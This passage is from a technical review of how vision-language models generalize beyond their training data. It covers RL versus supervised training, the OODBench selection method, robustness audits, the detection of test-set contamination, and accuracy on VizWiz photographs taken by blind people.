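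In one task, the model sees four playing cards and has to write an equation that uses each number once and equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test with changed rules, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the instructions say so. The other task is to follow directions through city streets. The training version uses compass directions such as "north", and the changed version uses "left" and "right". Each task comes in a text version and a version with images. These are the scores under the changed rules:

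| Task | Starting model | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Supervised training lowered all four scores, and reinforcement learning raised them. Chu and colleagues also changed the images between training and testing, from cards in black suits to cards in red suits, and from routes in New York to routes in other cities. Reinforcement learning again generalized better. On a navigation benchmark with several cities, it reached 77.8%, compared with an earlier best of 44.0%.

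The contrast between the training methods is less simple than the paper's title suggests. The fall in navigation accuracy from 80.8% to 1.3% doesn't necessarily mean the model had memorized routes. A model that keeps answering "north" when only "left" and "right" are accepted will score close to zero even if it can work out the route. On the card task, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by only about three points, and the model still failed on 85% of hands.

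The successful method also included supervised training, which Chu and colleagues used before reinforcement learning to stabilize the format of the model's answers. A checking program then gave the model feedback and let it try again. Allowing more attempts improved generalization, so some of the method's advantage may come from this chance to revise.

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, accept that reinforcement learning generalizes better but offer another explanation, based on which examples it learns from. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model answers each question several times. An answer with reward *r* gets the weight

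*A* = (*r* − mean) / (standard deviation + δ),

where δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of eight answers are right, the right ones get about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns almost nothing from the question. Reinforcement learning therefore skips the hardest examples, but supervised training does not.

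To test this, Lu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL models answer each training example eight times. They called an example easy if all eight answers were right, hard if none was, and medium otherwise. They then ran supervised training on equally large sets of each kind. One task was to name the object in an ImageNet picture. The other was to draw a box around an object described in words, with RefCOCO as the training dataset. The table shows how accuracy changed for the 7-billion-parameter model, in points:

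| Test | Easy examples | Medium examples | Hard examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (in-distribution) | +1.0 | +7.3 | +7.1 |
| ImageNet-R, art and other renditions | +2.1 | +1.4 | −14.1 |
| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen to fool models | +1.0 | +1.4 | −6.2 |
| RefCOCO (in-distribution) | +1.0 | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| Ref-L4, other images and descriptions | +1.5 | +2.1 | +0.4 |
| Lisa, other images and descriptions | +1.6 | +1.1 | −1.0 |

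Training on hard examples improved ImageNet accuracy as much as training on medium ones, but it greatly reduced accuracy on renditions (ImageNet-R). The pattern was similar for the 3-billion-parameter model, which lost 9.3 points on ImageNet-R after training on hard examples. The effect was much smaller in the box-drawing task.

Lu and colleagues report that supervised training without the hard examples generalized better than reinforcement learning, was more stable, and needed less computation. If so, the choice between the two methods matters less than Chu and colleagues' title suggests. But the card and navigation tests changed the rules, and the results for classification and box drawing don't show that removing hard examples would prevent failures when the rules change.

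It is also unclear why the hard examples are harmful. Some may be difficult pictures. Others may have wrong labels, or labels that differ from the name the model would give, which matters because ImageNet answers had to match the label exactly. Training on those examples would teach the model ImageNet's names for things, which would raise its ImageNet score without improving its vision. Checking a sample by hand would show how common such labels are.

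## General-purpose models whose training data is unknown

The training data for a copy of ALBEF trained on VQAv2 is documented, so anyone can check that the model never trained on VizWiz, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether GPT-5 did. According to *Molmo2* (2026), the paper on a family of models with public training data, outsiders know little about how developers train the best commercial models. Most developers of downloadable models also withhold their data or their methods.

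Whether a benchmark is out of distribution (OOD) depends on the model's training data. Where that data is public, the in-distribution and OOD labels used for earlier models often no longer apply. For example, GQA is an OOD test for ALBEF trained on VQAv2, but it is an in-distribution test for LLaVA-1.5, whose fine-tuning data includes VQAv2, GQA and Visual Genome.

Publishing all the data wouldn't fully solve the problem. Older OOD tests used categories absent from training, and choosing them requires a complete list of the categories that were present. *OODBench* argues that no such list is possible for models trained on the open web, because their concepts have no fixed boundaries. A model trained on billions of web images has probably come across some blurred soup cans, so the important question is how common they were, which researchers can only guess without the data.

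### Substitutes for a known training set

When the training data is unknown, one option is to test the model on material newer than it is, since a question that didn't exist during training can't have leaked. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (July 2026) reports GPT-5.5 scores of 55.8% to 84.7% on three groups of tasks, 13 to 19 points above GPT-5's. But new material can still be familiar to a model, since a photograph of a kitchen taken yesterday looks much like the kitchens in COCO.

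Private test sets offer similar protection. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, cites possible exposure to test images during training as a reason for building its visual benchmark, *VISTA*. But a model may have seen the images even if the answers are secret. VQAv2's official test answers are private, but its photographs come from COCO, which anyone can download. Testing a commercial model also usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers.

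Rare objects and settings come closer to the original idea of OOD. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) says that most evaluations have used simple COCO scenes, and introduces images of complex social behavior instead. But rare scenes are often also harder, so a low score on them could come from either their rarity or their difficulty.

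Researchers can also alter public questions, as in the chart tests that preceded CharXiv. This is the best of these methods for detecting memorized answers, but it shows less about how models handle unfamiliar images, because a good altered copy stays close to the original.

### How OODBench chooses its examples

*OODBench* looks for objects that are present in an image but only weakly associated with it. Its images come from COCO, from LVIS, which has finer object labels, and from two collections of driving scenes, nuScenes and Cityscapes. The selection works as follows:

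1. CLIP and BLIP-2 each score how well the name of a labelled object fits the image, compared with other names.
2. A model flags the object if its score is below 0.05 or if another name scores higher.
3. Objects that only one of the two models flags form the easier group, OOD-S. Objects that both flag form the harder group, OOD-H.
4. People check samples of the result.

Suppose CLIP gives a street photograph 0.90 for "car", 0.07 for "person" and 0.01 for "handbag", which falls below the threshold. Taken literally, the second rule would also flag the person, and every other labelled object except the top-scoring one. The researchers probably didn't apply it that broadly, because in one of their experiments, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 cut the harder group from 9,882 examples to 4,274.

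The theory behind the scores uses pointwise mutual information. For an image *x* and a description *c*, this is

PMI(*x*, *c*) = log [*p*(*x*, *c*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*c*))].

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero if an image and a text occur together as often as chance would predict, and log 8 if they occur together eight times as often. For any one image, an ideally trained CLIP-style model gives scores that rise with PMI. A low CLIP score should therefore indicate a weak association in CLIP's training data. It is a further assumption that the association is also weak in GPT-4o's training data.

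*OODBench* has about 40,000 questions. For each object, it includes one question on whether the image contains the object and one on whether it does not, so always answering "yes" scores 50%. The table shows accuracy on these questions and on in-distribution (ID) questions, which come from random image-category pairs, excluding the flagged ones.

| Model | ID | OOD-S | OOD-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8 | 64.5 | 63.2 |
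| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 89.1 | 64.4 | 61.1 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 84.8 | 63.0 | 60.7 |
| InternVL2-8B | 90.9 | 69.6 | 59.1 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7 | 72.4 | 58.5 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7 | 68.7 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.7 | 73.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4 | 64.7 | 68.7 |
| Gemini | 91.1 | 71.8 | 63.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 73.4 | 65.1 |

Accuracy drops by 22 to 33 points from ID to OOD-H. *OODBench* reports that accuracy falls steadily across the three groups for every model, but Qwen2.5-VL did better on the harder group than on the easier one. On questions whose right answer was "yes", LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell from 84% to 41% and GPT-4o's from 96% to 71%.

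These losses on everyday objects are large, but it isn't clear that unfamiliarity causes them. An object that CLIP barely associates with a picture is likely to be small, partly hidden or far from the center, and the ID questions aren't matched for these traits. Human scores on both groups of questions would help identify the cause. For commercial models, *OODBench* argues that the examples must be OOD because accuracy falls by about as much as it does for open models, but any sufficiently hard test could produce the same result.

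Selecting examples that two models handled badly could also have exaggerated the drops, as it did in AdVQA, but there is some evidence against a large effect. LLaVA-NeXT uses CLIP's image encoder, yet its drop was the smallest of the ten. When the researchers used other scoring models to select COCO examples, the accuracy of the four models they retested changed by at most 2.2 points.

Telling the models to work through the information step by step raised Gemini's OOD-H accuracy from 63.5% to 73.5% and InternVL2's from 59.1% to 69.3%. Both models improved only on questions whose right answer was "no", and did slightly worse on those whose right answer was "yes". The instruction isn't a general remedy, since it lowered GPT-4o's ID accuracy from 92.0% to 78.1%.

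### An audit across three tasks

Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested 22 models on images that are difficult because of what they show. They used three kinds:

- Images with misleading text, such as a wrong name on a sticker or printed digitally over the picture.
- ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unedited photographs that older classifiers got wrong with less than 15% confidence in the right answer. People get about 90% of them right.
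- Generated pictures of animals, from prompts such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day". A program revised the prompts over eight rounds to find those whose pictures most often fooled a classifier.

CLIP's classification accuracy on the generated animals was only 38.3%. Jia and colleagues also tested "robust" versions of CLIP, which had extra training to resist deliberate tampering with pixels. These versions were less accurate than ordinary CLIP on ImageNet-A (34.2%) and on photographs with misleading labels (31.6%). The most robust family overall was SigLIP2, whose models are newer and also trained to match images with text.

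The segmentation task was to mark the part of an image that a phrase describes. Printed text and the generated animals lowered performance substantially. The text affected BLIP-2 less than it affected the other models, but BLIP-2 segmented poorly overall, especially on ImageNet-A and the generated animals.

For VQA, Jia and colleagues printed misleading text on VQAv2 images. They also had GPT-4o write questions and answers about ImageNet-A and the generated animals. Accuracy fell on all three tests, and the models with SigLIP2 encoders were again the most robust. BLIP-2 was more robust with FLAN-T5 as its language model than with OPT, which suggests that the language model affects robustness to unusual images. The comparison is not fully controlled, because one of the OPT versions received worked examples and the others did not.

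Only the printed-text version of VQAv2 isolates a change in the images. The other two tests also have new questions, and their answers come from a model that makes mistakes. The ranking of image encoders is also uncertain for VQA. CLIP supplied features to an older VQA network, while SigLIP2 was part of PaliGemma 2, a complete vision-language model. PaliGemma 2's language model or training data could account for some of SigLIP2's lead.

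### Test questions in the training data

A model trained on a test's questions can score well by reproducing memorized answers. Web-scale training data is likely to include test questions, because people repost benchmarks on many sites and searching billions of documents for every copy takes a lot of computation.

*Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations* (Park, Cai and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that uses altered copies of multiple-choice questions, such as one about the speed limit on a road sign. To make a copy, the researchers pick a different option at random as the new right answer. GPT-4o describes how the picture would look if that answer were true, and an image generator draws it, keeping the outlines of the original. People discard any result that doesn't have one clear answer.

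A model that reads the sign should get both versions right, while one that remembers "35" should fail when the new sign shows 45. To check this, Park and colleagues deliberately trained models on two benchmarks, MMStar and RealWorldQA, a set of questions about real-world scenes. These are some of the MMStar results:

| Model | Original questions | Altered copies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, clean | 37.8 | 69.3 |
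| LLaVA-1.5-7B, after three passes through the test with LoRA | 54.3 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, clean | 62.0 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, after one pass with LoRA | 78.4 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, after three passes training the whole language model | 99.0 | 56.0 |

The clean models did better on the altered copies than on the originals, partly because the generator often makes the important detail larger and clearer. The contaminated models did worse on the copies, even though the questions were easier. Flaws in the generated pictures can't explain that drop, since the clean models handled the same pictures well. Park and colleagues found the same pattern with real photographs from NaturalBench, which pairs each question with two images that have different answers. A contaminated LLaVA scored 98.6% on the images it had trained on and 53.1% on the other image in each pair, while the clean model scored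 about 66% on both.

Rewording the test questions before training didn't hide the leak. Other detection methods were less reliable. One treats improved accuracy without the image as a sign of contamination, but the text-only score of one contaminated LLaVA model fell from 19.4% to 8.7%.

The signal is much weaker when the test is a tiny part of the training data. Park and colleagues mixed RealWorldQA into LLaVA's 665,000 fine-tuning examples and trained for one pass. The model scored 51.8% on the original questions and 50.0% on the altered copies, a difference of eight answers out of 440. A drop that small would be weak evidence by itself, although the result is more suspicious because the clean model improved by 4.3 points on the altered copies.

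These experiments show that the method can catch known leaks. In *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, Song, Lai and colleagues (2024) tested twelve released models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They shuffled the options in multiple-choice questions so that the right answer always moved. They also asked models to fill in missing words in captions, then repeated the test with the captions translated into Chinese and back. A model that had memorized the original should do worse on the changed version.

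Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 5.3 points on training questions from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and 2.4 on its test questions. Most models' scores barely changed on the test questions, and MMStar, a newer benchmark, showed less sign of leakage. Song and colleagues conclude that leakage is significant, especially in commercial models and older benchmarks. They also find signs that some of it comes from text-only pretraining, before a model is trained on images.

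Many of the individual results are too small to support that conclusion. Song and colleagues count a loss of 0.2 points as minor leakage. On the 1,340 ScienceQA test questions, shuffling changed 10.5% of LLaVA-1.5's answers from right to wrong and 11.8% from wrong to right. With that many changes, chance alone could move the score by about 2.5 points either way. Claude's loss on the test questions is within that range, but its loss on the training questions is probably not due to chance.

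Some altered copies of a test set cannot reveal memorization. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) added true but irrelevant information to the images of 506 public questions, most of them about mathematics. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 78.1% and GPT-4o's from 76.7% to 69.2%. The right answers stayed the same, so a model that remembered them would still have scored well and might have looked robust.

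### Telling leakage from a distribution gap

Leakage raises the score on the public test and leaves the score on a new test unchanged. The result looks just like a failure to generalize. Suppose a model would score *a* on the public test without leakage, leakage adds *l*, and the model scores *b* on the new test. The measured gap is

(*a* + *l*) − *b* = (*a* − *b*) + *l*.

Altered copies can show that *l* is above zero, but they don't measure it well. In the MMStar experiment, training on the test for one pass raised Qwen2-VL's score by 16.4 points, from 62.0% to 78.4%. Its score was then 7.1 points lower on the altered copies than on the originals, while the clean model's was 16.2 points higher, a difference of 23.3 points. This exceeds the true inflation because a remembered answer is always wrong on an altered copy, whereas a model that didn't remember the question might have answered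 correctly.

A better measure would use unreleased questions from the original collection, like the part of VQAv2 in GRIT. If a model scores 85% on the public questions, 78% on unreleased ones and 65% on a new dataset, leakage probably explains the 7-point drop from public to unreleased questions. The further 13-point drop on the new dataset comes from unfamiliarity or from differences in difficulty or scoring. This only works if the unreleased questions are as hard as the public ones and are not in the training data.

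A test's publication date can also help show whether leakage caused the gap. If a model that predates the public test shows the same gap as newer models of similar accuracy, leakage can't be the main cause.

Training on a dataset's official training questions is legitimate, but it makes the test in-distribution and can look like leakage. Song and colleagues trained LLaVA with and without COCO's training captions, then tested both versions on COCO's validation captions. Rewording the validation captions lowered the score by 3.2 points for the version trained on COCO captions and by 0.6 for the other. The version trained on COCO captions may have learned how COCO's annotators write. A model can therefore fail a leakage test because it has learned a dataset's style, which is also a cause of ordinary accuracy gaps between datasets.

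### Ordinary VQA tests

*Molmo2* reports scores for commercial and open models on several public tests. The table adds whether each model was trained on VQAv2. MMMU has college-level questions in many subjects.

| Model | Trained on VQAv2? | VQAv2 | RealWorldQA | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Undisclosed | 79.7 | 80.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Undisclosed | 74.1 | 73.6 | 85.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Undisclosed | 77.0 | 61.1 | 77.8 |
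| Qwen3-VL-8B | Undisclosed | 82.3 | 71.5 | 69.6 |
| Molmo2-8B | Probably | 87.0 | 77.6 | 53.0 |
| MolmoE-1B | Yes | 83.9 | 60.4 | 34.9 |

MolmoE-1B, a small model from 2024, beats GPT-5 by 4.2 points on VQAv2 but trails it by 20.4 on RealWorldQA and 46.9 on MMMU. MolmoE-1B probably leads on VQAv2 because it learned from that benchmark's training set how the annotators phrase their short answers, not because it understands everyday photographs better.

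GPT-5 scores 79.7% on VQAv2, close to the 80.8% that people score. Models that score higher than people are probably better mainly at predicting what ten particular annotators wrote. VQAv2 is therefore a weak measure of visual ability for the strongest general-purpose models, and a drop in accuracy from VQAv2 to another dataset is hard to interpret.

### Photographs taken by blind people

Models trained on VQAv2 used to lose the most accuracy on VizWiz, where ALBEF and PaliGemma scored only 20% to 23%. In early 2026, Wizwand's *Visual Question Answering on VizWiz (val-lite)*, a leaderboard that collects results from papers, lists 53.7% for a version of Qwen2.5-VL and 47.0% for InternVL3 on a reduced validation set. InternVL3's score is about the same as the 47.1% that ALBEF reached after training on VizWiz, and Qwen2.5-VL's is higher, though both are below the 75% that people reach. It is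 unclear whether either newer model was trained on VizWiz.

Some of this improvement may have little to do with vision. About a third of VizWiz questions have the answer "unanswerable", and a prompt can instruct a model to give that answer when a photograph isn't clear enough. VizWiz's reference answers also limit what a score can show. In one example from Hugging Face's *VizWiz VQA*, an online copy of the dataset, three annotators wrote "windows 7", three wrote "unanswerable" and one wrote "windows 7 home premium". A model that gives the most detailed answer would score 0.3, while one that answers "unanswerable" would score 0.9.

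A study of product photographs avoids much of this problem. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, selected 1,859 VizWiz photographs of packaged products and checked whether captions from GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.2 90B and Molmo 72B identified the product. The best model was right on 98% of the photographs without quality problems, but the best accuracy was 75% on those with blur, bad framing, rotation or other problems. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell to 69% when a photograph had several problems at once.

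All of these photographs came from blind people, so the image source by itself no longer seems to cause much difficulty. But the models are still less accurate on bad photographs from that source than on good ones. Garg and colleagues found that rounded cans and nutrition facts panels also lowered accuracy. Some photographs lack the information a model would need. But sighted people can recognize the products in the paper's example pictures, and none of the four models identified those products fully and correctly.

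Adding artificial blur to a clean photograph gives a better-controlled test, because the same picture exists in both versions. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) found in *VLM-RobustBench* that mild "glass blur", which resembles looking through textured glass, lowered nine models' accuracy on a general benchmark by an average of 8.1 points. Severe darkening lowered it by only 1.6 points. But these tests start from pictures that someone had already framed around the subject. A blind person's photograph can be blurred, rotated and missing half of the label at once, so an average over separate distortions could badly underestimate the loss.

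The gap matters to the people who use these tools. In Garg and colleagues' survey of 86 blind and low-vision people, about two thirds said they would most often use AI to read a food label or identify a toiletry. Many also said that taking a good photograph was the hardest part. The stronger models that OpenAI and Google have released since GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash may make fewer mistakes. Testing them on the same 1,859 photographs would show how much of the gap remains, although the photographs come from a public dataset and may now be in the models' training data.
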